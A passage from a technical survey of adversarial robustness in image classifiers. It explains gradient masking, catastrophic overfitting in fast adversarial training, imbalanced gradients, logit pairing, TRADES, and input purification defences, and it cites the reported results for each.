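Differentiating with respect to the input x gives

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

where p_i is the probability that the network assigns to class i. When the network is very confident in the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term almost disappears. With two classes, both terms have the weight 1 / (1 + eᵐ), where m is the correct class's lead. A lead of 5 gives a weight of 0.0067, a lead of 20 gives 2 × 10⁻⁹, and a lead of 100 gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

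PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient should not matter unless computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. Networks usually run in single precision, which cannot reliably represent numbers much smaller than 10⁻³⁸. If a gradient below that becomes zero, PGD stops moving, as it did in the rounding example.

Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 100 can produce this effect. A lead of 3 becomes a lead of 300, but the network's prediction doesn't change for any possible image, so its true robust accuracy stays the same.

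Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem in reverse by shrinking the already large logits of a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had very little effect. Dividing the logits was enough to make PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate.

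On the full test set, the network classified 81.30% of natural images correctly, and APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 79.67%. Targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to 41.16%, and AutoAttack as a whole reduced it to 40.22%, so APGD with cross-entropy alone overestimated robustness by more than 39 percentage points. Atzmon and colleagues had published 43.17%, close to the AutoAttack result, so the masking had not misled them.

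DLR stands for *difference of logits ratio*. Let z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and so on be the logits in descending order. Then

DLR = −(z_y − the largest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For logits of 10, 7, 4 and 1, where the first class is correct, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −300/600, which is also −0.5, and adding a constant to all of them does not change the loss. The loss is positive only when the prediction is wrong. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because dividing by z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎ would give −1 for every correctly classified image, so the gradient would be zero and the attack could not use it.

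The targeted version pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎))

Averaging the third and fourth logits prevents the loss from being constant when t is the class with the third-largest logit.

Across 43 networks, average accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the CW loss and 48.53% with untargeted DLR. The CW loss does not saturate as cross-entropy does, but it depends on the scale of the logits. On individual networks, the CW loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. DLR still needs usable gradients, so it does not solve the problem of discontinuous networks such as the one by Xiao and colleagues, where it left accuracy at 32.34%.

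### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can also learn to mask its gradients, most visibly in one-step adversarial training, which saves time by using FGSM instead of PGD to make the training images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a CIFAR-10 network this way in about 12 minutes. It correctly classified 85.18% of natural images but 0.00% of images attacked with PGD at 8/255. They called the failure *catastrophic overfitting* because such a network gains some robustness early in training and then suddenly loses it.

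In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who measured only FGSM accuracy would have thought the model had become much more robust.

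FGSM's single step finds the worst point only if the slope keeps the same direction throughout the box of allowed perturbations. Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss only where FGSM lands, so the network can reduce its training loss by curving the loss surface. For example, let t be the distance moved in FGSM's direction, as a fraction of the maximum allowed, and let the added loss be 4t(1 − t). The loss increases at t = 0, so FGSM jumps to t = 1, where the added loss is 0. PGD with steps of a quarter of the maximum reaches t = 0.5 in two steps, where the added loss is 1.

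Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending with *gradient alignment*, the average cosine between the gradient at a natural image and the gradient at a random point in its box. A value of 1 means that the loss is linear there, and a value near 0 means that the gradients are nearly perpendicular. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. However, Sivashankar's *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) found with a simple network that keeping the loss nearly linear may be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

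Two recent papers explain the collapse differently. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern instead of the image. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, attributes it to drift in the network's weights. Pan saved the weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two saved versions, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while natural accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network with the averaged weights stayed robust throughout.

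Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the average to the collapsed version. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but accuracy under PGD lost about 70% of its value. Minimizing the training loss therefore did almost nothing to push the weights back toward the robust ones.

After the collapse, a network can look robust to PGD as well as to FGSM. The network's accuracy rose to 86% under PGD with three steps of 2/255, although ten-step PGD broke it. A feature gap measured with the three-step attack would have come mostly from images that the network still classified correctly.

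### Remedies for the collapse

Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point in the box. With a step of 10/255, the network kept 46.06% accuracy under PGD, but with a step of 16/255 its accuracy fell to 0.00% again. They suggested that random starts help by making the training examples more varied.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a simpler reason why random starts help, which is that they make the perturbation smaller. After a random start and a step of 10/255, with any excess over the budget cut off, the typical change to a pixel is about 7/255 instead of 8/255, and the loss is closer to linear over the shorter distance. Training with FGSM and a step of 7/255, without a random start, gave 45.35% accuracy, compared with 45.60% for random starts and 36.35% for the full 8/255 step. All three networks used early stopping.

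Random starts do not remove the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts raised the largest workable perturbation budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy was 0% at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that in longer training, random starts only delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. The paper's remedy is to start FGSM from perturbations found earlier in training, which makes the adversarial examples stronger.

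Other methods penalise the bending of the loss directly. GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds a term to the loss that rewards gradient alignment. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, perturb hidden features as well as pixels. Each layer's perturbation follows the sign of the loss gradient at that layer. Training already computes these gradients when it backpropagates to the pixels, so the method needs about as much compute as FGSM. To a first approximation, this penalises the size of the feature gradients, which keeps the loss closer to linear. Park and Lee used AutoAttack to check that the result was not due to masking. *SORA* (2026) describes methods that adapt the size of the attack step during training.

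Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combines this with a loss that penalises differences between the logits for natural and adversarial images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs without resets collapsed, compared with none of the four runs with resets. Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is still consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

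Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods using the same architecture and training schedule. The table shows some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with Pan's later result added:

| Training | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step, no remedy | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| Random start | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| More noise, without clipping (N-FGSM) | 47.77% | 32 minutes |
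| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 minutes |
| Start from earlier perturbations | 49.89% | 44 minutes |
| Resets to the average weights | 50.45% | 63 minutes |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 117 minutes |

The benchmark keeps the version of a network with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, which is why the network without a remedy did not score zero. This usually selects a version from before the collapse, but it fails if the collapsed network also resists ten-step PGD. Over three runs, one method, ELLE, averaged 50.74% under ten-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 3.46 points, and 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those AutoAttack figures, so one run had probably collapsed undetected by PGD. Pan also reports a collapsed run that kept a high score under ten-step PGD on held-out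 images but lost its robustness on the test set.

### Imbalanced gradients

An attack can fail even when every gradient is correct and well above zero. The CW loss, also called the margin loss, is z_max − z_y, where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_max is the largest logit among the wrong classes. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients of z_max and −z_y. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes cases in which one of these two gradients is much larger than the other and points the attack in a poor direction.

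Their toy example has one input, x = 0, and a budget of 2. The network predicts class 1, which is correct, as long as z₁ is at least z₂. Suppose, for illustration, that the slope of z₂ at 0 is −1 and the slope of −z₁ is +3. The total slope is +2, so the attack moves right to x = 2, where both z₁ and z₂ have fallen and the prediction is still correct. At x = −2, z₂ is larger than z₁ and the prediction is wrong. An attack that aimed only to increase z₂ would have moved left and succeeded.

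The attack in this example uses its whole budget, so it may change the features substantially. A feature gap measured on its output would reflect movement towards a lower score for the correct class, but not movement towards a wrong class.

To measure the problem in real networks, Ma and colleagues defined the *gradient imbalance ratio*. It uses only the pixels where the two gradients have opposite signs. These pixels form two groups, according to which gradient is larger. The ratio compares the total size of the combined gradient in the two groups, with the larger total on top. The following example has three pixels:

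| Pixel | Gradient of z_max | Gradient of −z_y | Combined | Larger gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | −z_y |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | z_max |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Not counted, same sign |

The totals are 2 for −z_y and 1 for z_max, so the ratio is 2. A high ratio is a warning, but it does not predict how far a score will fall. The MART defence had a higher ratio than the Sense defence, yet its robustness was more than 11 points higher under an attack that Ma and colleagues designed for imbalanced gradients.

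That attack, *margin decomposition*, increases only one of the two terms, z_max or −z_y, for the first 20 of its 100 steps, alternating between them across restarts. It uses the full margin loss for the remaining 80 steps. Each stage starts with steps of twice the budget so that the attack can cross flat regions, then gradually shrinks them. Reversing the order of the two stages made the attack weaker.

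Ma and colleagues tested 17 adversarially trained defences on CIFAR-10. The table shows the four defences whose scores fell most from their level under ordinary PGD, with standard adversarial training for comparison:

| Defence | PGD | Margin decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 39.39% |
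| Sense | 60.61% | 39.91% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% |

More computation helped PGD only slightly. On 1,000 test images, using 400 steps and 100 restarts lowered the measured accuracy of feature scattering from 68.64% to 64.10%. AutoAttack works much better because targeted DLR tries each wrong class in turn. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with versions of margin decomposition, no score fell by more than 0.4 points.

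### The label-smoothing control

The three defences with the largest drops all use *label smoothing*. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, while label smoothing splits a share of the target probability equally among the other classes. This encourages the network to keep the logits of all the wrong classes at about the same value, whatever the image, so their gradients become small and the gradient of −z_y dominates.

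Ma and colleagues tested this explanation by adding label smoothing to networks that were otherwise trained in the same way:

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural images only | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Natural images, label smoothing | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial training, label smoothing | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

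The second row is the clearest evidence. This network never trained on adversarial examples, and the stronger attack reduced its accuracy to zero, yet its accuracy under PGD was 10.86%. Label smoothing had made PGD less effective without making the network more robust. When used in adversarial training, label smoothing added almost 6 points of accuracy under PGD and none under the stronger attack.

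This helps explain why feature scattering scored so well. It trains with label smoothing, it has a high imbalance ratio, and PGD broke more of its images by increasing z_max alone than by using the full margin loss. Optimal-transport matching is therefore not needed to explain its high PGD score. But label smoothing added only 6 to 11 points in the control experiment, while PGD overestimated feature scattering's robustness by 27 points, so other parts of the method probably contributed. Sense also shows that label smoothing is not the only cause. It stops perturbing each training image once the loss reaches a set threshold, and Ma and colleagues suspect that this affects the logits similarly.

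Label smoothing is still common in this research. Pan and Yao's benchmark applies it to its training methods, and several of the best one-step methods score about 6 points lower on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack than under 50-step PGD. Imbalanced gradients may explain some of that difference, though AutoAttack is also stronger in other ways.

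## Training outputs to match: logit pairing and TRADES

Training can also narrow the gap at the network's output, by penalising differences between the logits or class probabilities of a natural image and its adversarial version. No later layer can amplify the remaining gap, so this looks safer than matching hidden features, but the penalty covers only the images that the training attack returns. Training can lower this penalty by keeping the outputs steady for every allowed perturbation, or by producing a loss surface on which the attack stalls, in which case the penalty itself has led to gradient masking.

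### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started from a limitation of adversarial training. It teaches the network that a perturbed cat is a cat, but not that it is the same cat as before. They added a term that compares the two images directly:

J + λ · average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

J is the cross-entropy loss on an equal mix of natural and adversarial images, z(x) is the list of logits for image x, and λ sets the strength of the pairing. Suppose the logits are (6, 1, 0) for a natural image of the first class and (3, 2, 0) for its adversarial version. The network already classifies both images correctly, and the cross-entropy on the adversarial image is only 0.35. Pairing still changes the network, because the squared distance between the logits is 10.

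Their main result was on ImageNet, where no defence had withstood multi-step white-box attacks. Under attacks targeted at a particular wrong class, with a budget of 16/255, the best earlier defence kept 1.5% accuracy, adversarial training on the same mixture of images kept 3.9%, and adversarial logit pairing kept 27.9%.

Every attack in the test used at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each, so it could move a pixel by at most 20/255. Each pixel's allowed range is 32/255 wide, so an attack that started near one end could not have reached the other, even with perfect gradients.

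### More steps on ImageNet

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They kept the same threat model, which gave the attacker full access to the weights, a budget of 16/255 and a randomly chosen target class. The released evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy substantially. They then ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps, or until it stopped making progress. The network classified 0.6% of the attacked images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the target class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

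To see why the short attack had failed, they plotted the loss around individual test images. Each plot shows the loss as height while the image varies in two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random pattern of pluses and minuses. Around some images, the paired network's loss surface was bumpier than an undefended network's, with a dip close to the original image. PGD needed more steps on the paired network, but at the full budget both networks had almost no accuracy left.

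The comparison with the published 27.9% is not exact. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network but replied that their published figures came from unreleased networks. The released network's classification training also used only natural images, whereas they mainly recommended combining logit pairing with adversarial training. The re-evaluation did not establish how well that combination works.

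### Pairing without an attack

Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that need much less computation and no adversarial images. *Clean logit pairing* penalises the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen natural images, which usually belong to different classes. *Logit squeezing* penalises the size of the logits. Both add random noise to the training images. Kannan and colleagues first tried clean logit pairing as a control experiment, and its high scores surprised them.

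Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained networks with all three methods and searched for better PGD settings. The table shows their results on 1,000 MNIST test images at a budget of 0.3:

| Training | 40 small steps | 200 large steps | 200 large steps, 10,000 restarts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
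| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Natural images with adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The two methods that need little compute had produced almost no robustness. Plots of their loss surfaces show many local peaks on which PGD can get stuck, so the result depends heavily on the starting point. If one start in 1,000 leads to a harmful input, 10,000 runs will almost certainly find one that a single run would almost certainly miss. Mosbach and colleagues confirmed this by recording the loss each of the 10,000 runs reached on individual images. A loss above 2.3 guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 10% and one of the nine others must have more. On some images, only a few runs exceeded that loss. A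 gradient-free attack with a single start also failed to expose the problem, leaving both networks with more than 44% accuracy.

Adversarial logit pairing did better. On CIFAR-10, at the large budget of 16/255, it kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for adversarial training on mixed images. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, pairing raised accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5% when half the training images were adversarial, but only from 16.3% to 16.5% when all of them were. Another network that Kannan and colleagues released fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

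The last two rows of the MNIST table give reason to doubt even these modest gains. Under the default attack, pairing appears to add 1.4 points to full adversarial training, but under the strongest attack it subtracts 2.3. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gains elsewhere came from real robustness or from a distorted loss surface that their attack had not fully overcome.

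### Does pairing just shrink the logits?

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, argue that pairing works largely by making the network less confident. An attack usually lowers the logit of the correct class and raises the others. The pairing term reduces the resulting gap by pushing the adversarial and natural logits towards each other. Cross-entropy on adversarial images already corrects the adversarial logits, typically with a loss about ten times as large as the pairing loss. Pairing therefore mainly adds the effect on natural images, where it lowers the correct logit and raises the wrong ones.

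The scale of the logits leads to the same conclusion. Multiplying all the logits by γ multiplies the pairing penalty by γ², so halving them cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing any prediction. Distances between hidden features have the same rescaling problem, but logits have no later layer whose weights could undo the shrinking. Only the cross-entropy loss counteracts the shrinking, because it favours confident predictions.

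In their experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, pairing reduced the variance of the logits on natural images from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding logit squeezing to ordinary adversarial training produced slightly more than half the improvement that pairing did. Adding it to a network already trained with pairing lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, as one would expect if pairing had already shrunk the logits enough.

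These improvements are in accuracy under 10-step PGD, so they could reflect masking as well as robustness. Summers and Dinneen also report more than 40% accuracy under that attack for a network trained only on natural images with label smoothing. In Ma and colleagues' control experiment, the accuracy of a network trained this way fell to zero under a stronger attack. Shrinking may therefore explain much of pairing's accuracy under PGD without explaining any true robustness.

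Small logits do not mask gradients by themselves, since shrinking the logits of a trained network can even help PGD. The masking must come from what the network learns while a penalty keeps its logits small. Small logits also cannot fully explain pairing's results on ImageNet, where Kannan and colleagues measured accuracy under PGD of 1.6% for label smoothing and 30.2% for pairing on the same architecture.

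### Deriving the TRADES loss

TRADES, the baseline in several comparisons above, also penalises a gap between outputs. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it by splitting the robust error in two. Consider two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a network that outputs one number f(x) and predicts its sign. An image counts as a robust error if the network already gets it wrong, or if the network gets it right but some allowed perturbation changes the sign:

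robust error = natural error + boundary error

The second kind of error, boundary error, is a disagreement between two outputs of the same network, so it can be identified without the label once f(x) is known to have the correct sign. A perturbed input x′ causes this error if f(x′) is zero or has the opposite sign from f(x), which makes the product f(x)f(x′) zero or negative.

Counting errors gives no useful gradient, so a trainer replaces each count with a smooth or piecewise linear loss that is never smaller. One choice is the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(0, 1 − a), which is at least 1 whenever a is zero or negative. This gives, for any positive λ,

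robust error ≤ average of [ φ(y f(x)) + max over x′ of φ( f(x) f(x′) / λ ) ]

If f(x) is 2 for an image of class +1 and the worst perturbation gives f(x′) = −1, the product is −2. With λ = 1, the second term is 3, which is larger than the one error it has to bound. If the worst perturbation gives f(x′) = 0.5 instead, the product is 1 and the term is 0. Zhang and colleagues prove a sharper version of this bound, measured against the lowest achievable natural error, and show that no bound of its kind is tighter for every dataset.

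For more than two classes, they replace the first term with cross-entropy and the second with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

cross-entropy(x, y) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i), and β = 1/λ. They call this step a heuristic, so the two-class guarantee does not carry over automatically. If the probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) for a natural image of the first class and (0.6, 0.4) for its perturbed version, the cross-entropy is 0.11 and the divergence 0.23. With β = 1, the two terms have similar weight. With β = 6, the matching term comes to 1.36 and dominates.

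The bound contains a maximum over all allowed perturbations, but training uses the best perturbation that PGD finds in about ten steps. As with the bound behind feature desensitization, the protection therefore depends on how close the attack comes to that maximum.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which accuracy and matching conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips each time the input increases by ε. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker who can shift inputs by up to ε can always move one to a region with the other label, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. As β grows, the TRADES loss favours the second classifier, because its output is the same for every input.

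### How TRADES differs from logit pairing

Logit pairing and TRADES search for different adversarial images. Logit pairing attacks the classification loss, then penalises the distance between logits, which the attack was not designed to increase. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues trained on targeted attacks, which lower the loss for one chosen wrong class. Engstrom and colleagues object that this training no longer approximates the worst case that adversarial training is supposed to cover. TRADES attacks the same divergence it penalises, so it searches for the image with the largest penalty.

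TRADES also applies cross-entropy only to natural images. It uses adversarial images only in the matching term, a KL divergence that compares probabilities instead of logits. Adding a constant to every logit of one image changes the pairing penalty but not the KL divergence. Shrinking all the logits towards zero still lowers both, because every input's probabilities approach the same uniform distribution.

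Kannan and colleagues had compared logit pairing with virtual adversarial training, an earlier technique that, like TRADES, maximises and then penalises a KL divergence. Logit pairing scored higher on MNIST, and they suspected that the gradients of the divergence could saturate.

PGD cannot maximize the divergence starting from the original image x, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there and its gradient is also zero. TRADES therefore first adds a tiny amount of random noise to x, with a standard deviation of 0.001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

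The resulting attack is a poor test of a trained network. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) measured accuracy under 20 steps of PGD on the divergence and found 68.87% for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and 68.03% for one trained with ordinary adversarial training. Zhou and colleagues found 48.52% under AutoAttack for TRADES on the same architecture. Measuring the output gap on images from TRADES' own attack would therefore miss many harmful perturbations.

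### TRADES under stronger attacks

Despite this, the original TRADES network has held up well. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and natural accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. They then trained a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, with β = 6. Its accuracy was 84.92% on natural images, 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% under 1,000 steps, so the extra steps that invalidated the logit-pairing result made almost no difference to TRADES.

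Croce and Hein later reduced the figure to 53.08% with AutoAttack. This is 3.35 points below the published result, close to the 3.00 points that the Mądry network lost. The gradient-free part of AutoAttack was also less effective on its own than any of the gradient-based parts. Nothing in these results suggests masking, so a penalty on the output gap can produce robustness that withstands much stronger attacks than the one used in training.

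### Identical settings, different seeds

One good network does not show that the method always works. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, repeated TRADES training on CIFAR-100 with identical settings, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the initial weights and the order of the images. Two of the runs ended like this:

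| Run | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | 24.41% | 20.27% | 4.14 points |
| Unstable | 28.72% | 10.42% | 18.30 points |

The unstable run's accuracy is 4.3 points higher than the stable run's under PGD, but only about half as high under AutoAttack. Choosing between the runs by PGD accuracy would therefore favour the wrong one, and choosing between epochs of a single run this way carries the same risk.

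Li and colleagues found that such failures become more common with:

- a smaller β
- smaller batches of training images
- a higher learning rate
- more classes, as in CIFAR-100 compared with CIFAR-10

Failures were rare at β = 6, the usual setting for CIFAR-10. The original network used that value, which helps explain why its result was good even though other runs were unstable. However, Zhang and colleagues had described any β from 1 to 10 as suitable, so a researcher can follow their advice and still choose one of the riskier low values to gain natural accuracy.

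Masking occurs more often when β is small, which is the opposite of what one would expect if too much matching caused it. One possible reason is that a small β lets cross-entropy on natural images dominate the loss. Training then strongly favors confident, sharply varying predictions, and it may reduce the loss more easily by hiding the resulting gap from a ten-step attack than by removing it. With a large β, any gap the attack finds adds heavily to the loss. This is only a conjecture, and it would not explain why smaller batches and higher learning rates also matter. Those settings make each weight update noisier or larger, which suggests that a run can start masking by chance.

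### Measuring whether the attack has finished

To find out what had gone wrong inside the unstable runs, Li and colleagues used two measures of how PGD behaves. The first is the *first-order stationary condition*, or FOSC, from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. It estimates how much further the loss could rise if the attack continued from its current point x′. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x′. Then

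FOSC(x′) = max over allowed points u of (u − x′) · g = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. For example, take an image with two pixels, a budget of 8 steps of pixel value, and a gradient of (0.3, −0.1). The attack has so far changed the pixels by +8 and +2. The first pixel is already at the best edge of its range. The second should go down to −8, a move of 10 that would raise the loss by about 10 × 0.1 = 1. The formula gives the same answer: 8 × 0.4 − (8 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1) = 1.

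FOSC is never negative. It is zero when every pixel is at the edge that the gradient points to, so the attack can gain nothing more by following the gradient. Wang and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship in adversarial CIFAR-10 images, with lower-FOSC images having a higher loss and fooling the network more often. They also found that FOSC predicted the final robustness of adversarially trained networks better than the training loss did.

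However, FOSC is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, including on a flat plateau where PGD has not moved. A network with logits so large that every gradient rounds to zero would get a perfect score. So although a high FOSC indicates that an attack has not converged, a low one does not show that the attack found the worst input. FOSC also depends on the size of the gradient, so a threshold chosen for one network may not suit another.

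The second measure is the average cosine similarity between the gradients that PGD computes at different steps. It is similar to the gradient alignment that Andriushchenko and Flammarion used to track catastrophic overfitting, but it is computed along the attack's path instead of at a random point. On a rugged loss surface, the gradient's direction keeps changing, so the similarity falls towards 0. Li and colleagues took the idea from *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Bae and Yoon's study of training with label smoothing and logit squeezing.

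In the unstable runs, FOSC was high, which means PGD was still far from a peak when it stopped. The gradients at different steps also pointed in less similar directions, so each step partly undid the progress of earlier ones. Both are signs of a rugged loss surface rather than a flat one, the same kind of distortion that Engstrom and colleagues saw in their plots for logit pairing.

### The matching term, self-healing and noise

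Li and colleagues trace the failure to the matching term, because the gradient of the KL divergence spiked in the unstable runs. This fits the incentive described at the start. Training lowers the term only on the images that the inner attack returns, so a surface that traps the attack near the original image lowers it easily. But the spike may be an effect of a rugged surface rather than its cause. Once the surface is rugged, small changes in the weights can greatly change the outputs for perturbed images, which would give the divergence a large gradient whatever had caused the ruggedness.

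Some unstable runs recovered without intervention, and their PGD scores stopped overstating their robustness later in training. Li and colleagues call this *self-healing*. Catastrophic overfitting usually looks much more permanent. Because of self-healing, a single check at the end of training can miss an unstable period in the middle, which matters if the researcher then picks a checkpoint saved during that period.

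The recovery suggested deliberately disturbing the network when it enters the bad state. The trainer monitors FOSC and adds Gaussian noise to the input images when FOSC rises above a threshold. Li and colleagues also recommend two simpler measures, choosing more stable settings and retraining from a different seed when a run fails.

Training with noise does not always prevent masking. Mosbach and colleagues trained their clean logit pairing and logit squeezing networks with noise throughout, and the networks still had almost no robustness. The remedy differs in adding noise only when FOSC shows that the inner attack is converging poorly. A network whose errors lie beyond a flat region of the loss would not trigger it.

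In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) has since built FOSC into an automated test that looks for masking before running attacks that need more computation. On RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, 92% of the configurations flagged by the preliminary screen had masked gradients, so 8% of the flags were false alarms. This figure doesn't measure how many masked networks the screen missed. Missing them is a more serious mistake for an evaluator, and FOSC's blind spot makes it likely.

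### Output matching since then

Researchers still use TRADES. *SORA* (2026) used it as a baseline with β = 6, the value originally recommended for CIFAR-10. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) used it with β = 5 to train networks that depend mainly on robust features, then measured how well they classify medical images. A failed run would do more harm in that study than in a baseline comparison, because the network's features would not be robust and the conclusions about which features medical images contain would be wrong. The study stopped training early based on accuracy on attacked validation images, which protects against this only if the validation attack works despite gradient masking.

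Direct matching of logits can also be part of a defence that holds up under AutoAttack, as in Pan's method for fast adversarial training.

Another result casts doubt on whether the remaining errors come from poor matching. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, compared the adversarial images that still fool an adversarially trained network with those it classifies correctly. The network's responses to an adversarial image and its natural version were closer together when the attack succeeded than when it failed. The margin condition may explain this. If the correct class leads by 0.5 on one image and by 5 on another, reducing the first lead by 1 changes the prediction, but reducing the second by 4 does not. Training that penalises the largest output gaps would concentrate on the second image, which the network already classifies correctly under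 attack.

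## Cleaning or rejecting inputs that look unnatural

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and address the gap when an input arrives. *Purification* makes the input look more like a natural image before classification. *Detection* measures how unusual the input or its features are and rejects the input above some threshold. Both work well against attacks made on the classifier alone, because those attacks aren't designed to hide how their inputs differ from natural images, but an attacker who knows about the defence can try to hide the difference.

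### Projecting images onto natural ones

PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a generative model to search the box around each input for the most probable image, then passes that image to the classifier. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier against perturbations of up to 8/255. They dismissed an attack on the purifier and classifier together because they expected the gradients to vanish over the purifier's many steps and take too long to compute.

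Athalye and colleagues instead approximated the gradient by treating purification as if it changed nothing, since a purified image is almost the same as the input. Attacks using this gradient reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

Defense-GAN replaces the input with the closest image that a generator can produce, on the assumption that the classifier handles such images correctly. On MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found images very close to test images that the generator could produce but the classifier got wrong. A perfect search would return these images unchanged, leaving Defense-GAN with 0% accuracy. The actual search often returns a slightly different image, which disrupted many attacks and left accuracy at 55%. The remaining robustness therefore came from search errors, which the defence's rationale does not account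 for.

These are two of the nine defences in the 2018 case study. The budgets differ, so the rows below are not a ranking:

| Defence | What it does | Dataset | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches | ImageNet | 0% |
| Random resizing | Resizes and pads the image at random | ImageNet | 0% |
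| Stochastic activation pruning | Drops hidden values at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects inputs with unusual neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image to a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | MNIST | 55% |
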